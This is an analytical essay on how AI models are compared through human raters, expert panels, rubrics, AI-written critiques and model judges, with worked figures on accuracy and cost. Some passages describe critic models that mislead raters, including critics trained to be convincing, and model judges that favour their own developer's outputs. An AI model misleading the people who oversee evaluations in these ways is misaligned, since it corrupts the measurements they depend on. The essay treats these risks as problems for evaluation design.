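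According to an internal document that Cox obtained, people who review other contractors' work must not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. They should instead judge the overall pattern of warning signs, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. A rater who writes comments may leave such signs, but one who only clicks A or B leaves little evidence besides the time taken, and a rater who uses a chatbot can avoid suspicion by waiting before clicking.

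Rewarding accuracy could strengthen the temptation to use a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot picks the better response 75% of the time, and pasting in the two responses and reading its answer takes 15 seconds. In the model with the fine, a rater who relied on it would earn $5.14 an hour, nearly five times the most a rater could earn by reading honestly.

The votes might become more accurate if crowdworkers let a chatbot choose for them. In Hartmann's task, the best language model was right 94.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers who claimed expertise averaged 68.5%. But a developer who wants human judgements would unknowingly be paying people for the answers of a chatbot the developer didn't choose, and that chatbot might be one of the models in the comparison.

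Raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts also tend to make the same errors. Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair, and 30 of them copy the verdict of one chatbot that always gives the same answer. If all the raters are equally accurate and the other 70 err independently, the average correlation between two raters' errors is about 0.09. By the earlier formula for the effective number of raters, the 100 votes are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Collecting one vote on each of many requests would reduce this problem, but any bias the chatbot had toward one model would remain.

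### What gold questions catch and miss

Gold questions are good at catching people who guess. Suppose a developer mixes in ten easy ones and removes any rater who gets fewer than eight right. A rater who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of passing, but one who skims and still gets 90% of the easy questions right has a 93% chance, even though they may be close to guessing on harder comparisons.

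Pang and colleagues checked that their hurried readers were making an effort by including questions that could be answered within 45 seconds, for example by searching for a quotation to find out who said it. Workers got 83.8% of these right, which confirmed that they were trying, but only 48.2% of the ordinary questions.

A harder entrance test can select for skill as well as effort. To join the project, workers needed more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They then read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, some of them deliberately ambiguous. Only 45 of the 148 people who took the test passed, so a nearly perfect work record was a poor sign of careful reading. Workers received $5 for taking the test and another $5 for passing, so the project spent about $21 per qualified worker, before platform fees.

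An entrance test measures what people can do when they know someone is checking. Gold questions hidden among ordinary tasks measure daily effort better, provided raters don't recognise them. A developer can also attach a fine to gold questions, which it cannot do with ordinary comparisons. If one task in ten is a gold question, its reward and fine must be ten times as large to give the same incentive. A rater in the model who earns $15 an hour would then gain or lose $14.10 on a single answer. Many people would reasonably refuse to work on those terms.

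Harder gold questions would be a better test of skill, but a developer would need about 66 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rater with 78% accuracy from one with 62%. At five minutes of reading per question, that would take each rater about five and a half hours. Measuring the average accuracy of a whole pool is more practical, because the developer can spread the questions across many raters.

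Another risk with hard questions is that the official answer may be wrong. A specialist who notices an error in the supposedly better response will choose the other one and fail, while a generalist who misses the error will pass. The developer should ask raters for their reasons before removing them for failing hard gold questions. Gold questions also do little to catch raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts, because chatbots can answer most easy ones correctly. Such a rater may have one of the best records in the pool.

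## Expert panels, AI assistance and model judges for frontier systems

When crowdworkers can no longer tell two strong models apart, a developer can rewrite the instructions or raise the pay. It can also hire specialists, show raters a model's criticism of the responses before they choose, or use a model as the judge. These three options can all improve accuracy, but their costs differ greatly and they fail on different comparisons.

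### Domain experts in 2024

Anthropic has published expert comparisons in its model cards, which describe a new model and its test results. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, reports that experts in several fields preferred Claude 3 Sonnet to Anthropic's older models 60% to 80% of the time. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published three months later, reports experts' win rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable model.

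| Experts' field | Win rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Elo lead (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 82% | 265 |
| Finance | 73% | 175 |
| Philosophy | 73% | 175 |
| Medicine | 68% | 130 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 58% | 55 |

The lawyers clearly saw a difference. Unless their errors favoured one model, the observed win rate cannot exceed their accuracy, so they must have picked the better response, by whatever standard they used, at least 82% of the time.

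Tests with fixed answers give some idea of what that standard was. Suppose raters care only whether an answer is right, and toss a coin when both models are right or both are wrong. If the models answer shares a and b of the questions correctly, the first model's win rate is

1/2 + (a − b)/2

On the hardest set of GPQA questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% and Claude 3 Opus 50.4%, so raters of this kind would prefer the newer model 54.5% of the time. The STEM experts' 58% is about what we would expect if both models often gave the same answer, though it looks low in the table.

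Correctness of that kind cannot explain the result in law. Claude 3 Opus had already scored 85% on a practice bar exam, so even a perfect score by its successor would produce a win rate of only 57.5%. The lawyers' preferences must have depended largely on things that multiple-choice questions do not measure. A response to an open-ended legal request can omit an argument or be badly organised, and a lawyer is well placed to notice either. But a more agreeable style could also have raised the successor's actual win rate, and Anthropic did not publish the lawyers' reasons.

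Anthropic acknowledged that human feedback is noisy and that the conversations raters start do not fully represent real use. It valued the comparisons because they can reveal differences that users care about and benchmarks miss. The 82% win rate may be a good example of such a difference, although the rate alone does not show whether legal skill explains it.

### Professionals judging finished work

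OpenAI later gave experts longer tasks and much more time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents. Each task included a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's deliverable with an AI system's, without being told which was which.

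The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each of the 220 tasks took nearly seven hours on average to complete, and judging a model's attempt took 109 minutes. At median US wages for those occupations, the judging cost $86, about a quarter of the cost of doing the work.

The researchers collected three deliverables per task from each model and had three people grade each one, which makes 1,980 gradings per model. At 109 minutes each, that is about 3,600 hours of work, worth $170,000 at median wages. Later gradings of the same task should have gone faster because the grader already knew the files, but experienced professionals also charge more than the median.

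Even with this much time, the graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the model's deliverable was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. They defined two graders' agreement as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Each grader would have been right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70) if one deliverable was always better, no grader declared a tie and the graders erred independently.

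When raters are right 82% of the time, a model's measured lead is just over a third smaller than its true lead. At that accuracy, a developer would need about 470 independent comparisons to detect a true win rate of 60%, compared with 2,900 if raters were right 63% of the time. Those 470 comparisons would take the professionals roughly 860 hours.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that expert graders agreed most on the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models approach the quality of human work, experts run into the same difficulty as crowdworkers, but later. Some of their disagreement may be legitimate, since two managers can want different slide decks.

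The researchers also had other experts review cases in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had lost to the human. About 23% of these second opinions favoured the model. Another 29% or so described the model's work as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic cases, about 3% of the total, included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Nearly half of the opinions called the model's work usable but weaker than the human's. A win rate treats all these losses alike, so a model that produces slightly plain reports can score the same as one that sometimes produces dangerous ones.

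Experts also respond to presentation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025, when experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on layout and other aesthetic qualities, while GPT-5 did better on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in place of characters in over half of its PDFs. Telling it to check its files, along with other changes to its set-up, raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

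Layout is part of the job in a professional document. A client can reasonably complain about a report full of black squares, whereas a numbered list in a chatbot's answer about medicine may add nothing. But a developer who wants to know which model reasons better about tax law would have to ask the experts about reasoning separately. The researchers also could not fully hide which model had done the work. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

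### Scores near the top of the scale

Scores rose quickly after 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure is generous because it counts a tie as much as a win. A model that wins 70% of comparisons and ties 15% scores 85%, but would score 77.5% if each tie counted as half a win.

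The same announcement contains a result that resembles the 2021 plateau. OpenAI also sells a "Pro" version of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the safety document for that release, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computing power on each request by working in parallel. One would expect it to do at least as well as the standard version, just as the experimenters in 2021 expected larger models to do better.

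| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | FrontierMath, hardest tier | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 27.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | 38.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 35.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | 39.6% | 90.1% |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and BrowseComp consists of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The Pro versions did better on both of these benchmarks, which have checkable answers, but slightly worse on GDPval.

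Chance could account for this. Assuming OpenAI kept the 2025 design of 1,980 gradings per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 2.3 points if every grading were independent, and about 7 points if the nine gradings of each task carried only as much information as one. The extra computing power may also do little for documents and spreadsheets, or the Pro versions may handle files worse. Still, the improvement on the two tests with fixed answers did not appear on GDPval.

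Patwardhan and colleagues argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because researchers can replace the human deliverable with a stronger model's once models regularly beat it. Making that change early would reduce the number of comparisons needed to tell strong models apart. Ignoring ties, GPT-5.5 beats the human with odds of 5.6 to 1 and Claude Opus 4.7 with odds of 4.1 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-5.5 should beat Claude Opus 4.7 about 58% of the time. A developer would need around 300 independent comparisons between the two models to detect that lead. Detecting it from their scores against the human would take about 1,060 comparisons for each model, because most of them would only confirm that both models beat the human.

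A model can also score well against a professional's deliverable and still fall short of the standard expected of an employee. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including two newer ones that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

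One reason for the difference may be how much the request explains. Graders called 89% of the tasks in GDPval's 220-task subset well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. An employer also judges work against an absolute standard, while a GDPval grader only picks the better of two pieces of work, and both could fall below that standard.

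### Expert knowledge in a reusable form

A specialist's time goes further if other people can reuse their knowledge. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, makes this possible with rubrics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion in a rubric states something a good or bad response would contain and carries a positive or negative number of points. The grader marks whether the response meets each criterion. A criterion may concern factual accuracy or whether the response sends the user to a doctor when it should.

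In the headache and warfarin example, a doctor could write a criterion that deducts eight points for recommending ibuprofen. A grader who had never heard of the interaction could then apply the criterion correctly. In the earlier formula, the doctor has supplied the knowledge that the recommendation is a flaw (k) and the flaw's proper weight (v), so the grader only has to notice it (n). With n at 0.8, accuracy on this flaw would rise from 68% to 90%.

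A rubric covers only what the doctor who wrote it thought of in advance. If a strong model makes a mistake or raises a useful point that the rubric doesn't list, a grader who follows the rubric will ignore it. Rubrics can also fail to distinguish between strong responses, as they did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

The quality of some work is too uncertain to grade with a rubric. Nobody knows for sure whether a research proposal is good until someone carries it out, and perhaps not even then. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final set of 92 pairs includes only judgements in which they were strongly confident. The estimated human agreement was 77%.

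Discussion lets a person who missed a flaw hear about it from a colleague, but it also lets the most persuasive person sway everyone else, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Dropping less confident judgements removes noise, but it also removes many of the close calls that matter when two proposals are both good. The 77% therefore describes relatively clear cases, and researchers would probably agree less often on an ordinary pair.

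Time was a constraint here too, and expertise helps little when experts haven't had time to read the material. A commenter on the web version of *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion took about 10 minutes per proposal, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. Professionals took more than ten times as long to judge a GDPval deliverable.

### How a model's critique helps a rater

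A developer can try to make better use of a rater's time by having a model critique the responses first. Before voting on the headache answers, the rater would see a note such as "Response A recommends ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin. This combination raises the risk of serious bleeding."

The note can help at each step. It points to the sentence, so a skimming rater is less likely to miss it. It supplies a fact the rater may not have known and explains why the flaw matters more than the friendly tone. Most importantly, it lets the rater check a specific claim instead of searching for flaws. An untrained reader can then confirm the danger with one web search, and someone judging an account of a 40-page lease could turn straight to the disputed clause.

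The critique helps only if the rater can tell good criticisms from bad ones. Suppose a critic makes one criticism at most per pair. With probability h it correctly identifies the flaw in the worse response, and with probability f it alleges a false flaw in the better one. The rater believes a true criticism with probability a and a false one with probability b. A rater who believes the criticism follows it, and otherwise chooses with their unaided accuracy q₀. Then

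q = ha + (1 − ha − fb)q₀

The table shows raters' accuracy with help from a critic that finds the real flaw 60% of the time and invents one 20% of the time. The raters believe 90% of true criticisms. All these numbers are hypothetical.

| Share of false criticisms believed | Generalist (68% unaided) | Specialist (90% unaided) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 79% |
| 30% | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85% | 94.5% |

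The gullible generalist gains a little, while the equally gullible specialist loses 11 points. The critic helps only if

ha / fb > q₀ / (1 − q₀)

To benefit from the critic, the generalist must accept just over two true criticisms for every false one. The specialist must accept more than nine, because false criticisms overturn choices that were usually right. A developer who moves from crowdworkers to experts therefore needs a more accurate critic, or experts who check its criticisms.

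### How a critique can mislead

Misleading criticisms are most dangerous when they are partly true. A critic might object to Response B because regular paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin. This is correct, but B had already told the person to let their clinic know if they needed paracetamol for more than a few days, and ibuprofen is still the greater danger. A rater who looks up the critic's claim will find support for it and move towards the wrong answer.

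A critic can also mislead raters when it flags nothing. If it usually finds the serious errors, raters may stop looking for others, and their accuracy on the errors it misses could fall below what they would have managed alone. The formula leaves this out because it holds unaided accuracy constant. The critic is likely to miss errors that it would have made itself, so the problem is worst when the critic and the model under test are closely related.

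A critic can even bias a comparison without making a single false claim. Suppose two models are equally good, and the critic never invents flaws but finds only those in model B's responses, with h at 0.6. The generalists in the table would be right 85% of the time when A's response was better and still 68% of the time when B's was. Model A would win

(0.5 × 85%) + (0.5 × 32%) ≈ 59%

of the comparisons, which is a lead of about 60 Elo points between equal models. Every note that the raters saw was accurate, so checking the notes one by one would not reveal the problem.

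Training can add to these risks if a developer rewards the critic for notes that raters find convincing. Wen and colleagues saw approval of wrong answers rise sharply after similar training, and the same may happen with critiques.

Raters seem willing to defer to the model. In Hwang and colleagues' follow-up, experts who saw a model's reasons kept their own answer only about one time in six. The model may often have been right, but 5% for b still looks optimistic.

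OpenAI used AI assistance more cautiously to build GDPval. A model screened each task that professionals submitted and flagged possible faults, such as a missing file or work that looked too simple. Patwardhan and colleagues told the professionals to treat these flags as suggestions, and the model could not change a task by itself. Anyone can easily check whether a file is missing, so a false alarm did little harm. Critiques of a proof or a diagnosis are harder to check, and a rater who doesn't understand the subject can only decide whether to trust the critic.

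A developer can test whether a critic helps by recording each rater's choice before and after they read the critique. On pairs with planted errors, the developer can count how often the critique turned a wrong choice into a right one and how often it did the opposite. The test should also include pairs in which both responses are correct. If one model's win rate on these pairs rises after raters read the critiques, the critic favours that model.

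### Agreement as a test of model judges

The cheapest option is to have a model do all the judging. It can read a long document in seconds and doesn't get tired, but the developer has to show that its verdicts can be trusted. Developers usually collect human labels for a sample of comparisons and report how often the model agrees with them.

OpenAI did this for GDPval with a grader based on GPT-5. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% between two professionals. A gap of 5 points sounds small. Under the same assumptions that gave the professionals an accuracy of 82%, however, the grader's would be about 74%, because

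(2 × 0.82 − 1)(2 × 0.74 − 1) ≈ 2 × 0.657 − 1

The model judge would need about 830 independent comparisons, instead of 470, to detect a true win rate of 60%. Running it again costs little, so random error alone would hardly matter.

The remaining errors were systematic, as the grader agreed less with the professionals on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues linked this to earlier findings that models often favour their own responses. Running the same grader more times would not remove such a bias. The grader also could not access the internet or run programs in languages other than Python, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. They released the grader as a convenience but still recommended human experts.

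A deeper problem is that validation by agreement treats the raters' mistakes as correct. Suppose crowdworkers label 1,000 pairs of responses and get 750 right, with most of their errors on pairs where the worse response is longer and more confident. A model judge that is right on every pair agrees with them 75% of the time. A second judge, which also favors long, confident answers, matches 700 of their correct labels and 200 of their wrong ones. It agrees with them 90% of the time but is right on only 750 pairs.

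A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will choose the second. In general, agreement between a judge with accuracy q_j and raters with accuracy q is

q·q_j + (1 − q)(1 − q_j) + 2c

where c is the covariance of their successes, which is positive if they tend to be right and wrong on the same pairs. Shared mistakes raise the score just as competence does. A perfect judge can never score above q, so any judge that agrees with the crowdworkers more often than they are right must be repeating some of their errors.

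The alternative annotator test, a method from 2025, sets a fairer standard than percentage agreement alone. It leaves out one human at a time and compares the model's labels and that person's labels with everyone else's to see which are closer. This shows whether the model could serve on the panel, but not whether the panel judges well. A model judge that shares the crowdworkers' preference for confident prose would pass more easily than one that does not.

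### Judges that resemble the crowd

Jha tested whether this happens in practice as part of a comparison of crowdworkers with experts. Jha had three freely available models judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons from MultiPref twice, with the order of the two responses swapped, and kept the items where a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreement with experts' majority | Agreement with crowdworkers' majority | Difference |
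|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three agreed more with the crowdworkers, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences in the table. The differences were smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, when Jha included the items on which a judge had changed its verdict, and two of the three were then compatible with zero. A first run of the second model on half as many items had not met the standard Jha set beforehand.

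A developer can therefore honestly report 54% or 47% for the same judge, depending on whom it hired to write the labels. The number is hard to interpret without a description of those people.

It is unclear why the judges lean this way. Jha suggests that developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, in which case the judges would have acquired the crowd's taste before anyone validated them. Jha could not test this without information about the three models' training data. The effect was smallest for the most consistent judge, which is evidence against an earlier explanation that Jha withdrew. It is also therefore uncertain whether the leading commercial models, which are much stronger, would show the effect at all.

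These figures also do not prove that the judges copied mistakes. The two experts often disagreed, and in those cases the "majority" label depends on a convention. Some of the crowdworkers' labels may have been better than the experts'.

Hiring experts for the validation sample does not fully settle which labels to trust. Jha compared MT-bench votes from the researchers who built the benchmark with votes from the experts they recruited. On items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, close to the 9.2% between experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref.

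Other details of the set-up changed the verdicts even more. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the first judge's choice on 44.6% of items and the other two judges' on about 24%. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, from a structured record to a single symbol, its verdicts matched its earlier ones just 47.2% of the time. Of the items that switched winner, 146 moved from A to B and 3 moved the other way. Developers can remove the effect of position by running both orders and averaging the results.

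### Judging work that nobody can mark

Model judges would be most useful where human experts are scarce, as they are for research ideas. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues gave the pairs of proposals in TASTE to several models. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, well below the estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points, so its true rate could be no better than chance or fairly close to the rate for people.

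The commenter who questioned whether 10 minutes was enough for the researchers also objected that the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. A judge with more time and tools might do better. But judges are scored against the researchers' preferences, so a judge would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. An outsider cannot tell those disagreements from mistakes until somebody has carried out the proposals.

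*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on a narrower question, whether a proposed machine-learning method would work. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a large research conference, and labels them using the soundness scores that peer reviewers gave the papers. These labels are firmer because soundness is closer to a matter of fact than preference is. But the reviewers could see the results in the finished papers, while the judge sees only the proposal, so part of any difference between their assessments would reflect the information each had.

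### What developers disclose about their raters

Readers can correct for a rater pool only if the developer describes it. Anthropic's early research papers gave a fair amount of detail about the platforms and the workers, and the full instructions from 2021 are public.

The Claude 3 model cards give less detail on much stronger models. The first card says that raters chatted with the models and chose between two responses at each turn, and it mentions instructions written for each kind of task. Neither card's win rates come with the text of those instructions, the number of raters, how long they took or what they were paid. "Experts in law" could mean partners at a firm or recent graduates, and JudgmentBench suggests that the difference might matter, since its most experienced lawyers agreed least with the intended ranking.

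Patwardhan and colleagues disclosed far more, including the grading time, the level of agreement and a formula for it, but left some gaps. The average of 14 years' experience describes the people who wrote the tasks, while OpenAI recruited additional professionals for grading. The researchers describe the experts as well compensated but give no rate. They based their cost estimates on national wage statistics, which they thought were probably too low for people this experienced.

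In April 2026, OpenAI listed GDPval scores for six models but did not state whether professionals or an automated grader had produced them. The difference matters because the GPT-5 grader was least reliable on strong OpenAI models, which made up four of the six. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted in October that OpenAI published no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

Patwardhan and colleagues published the agreement between graders, so readers can estimate how accurate the professionals were. The Claude 3 cards do not include this figure, so readers cannot tell whether the 58% from STEM experts reflects a small improvement judged accurately or a large one that less accurate raters partly missed.
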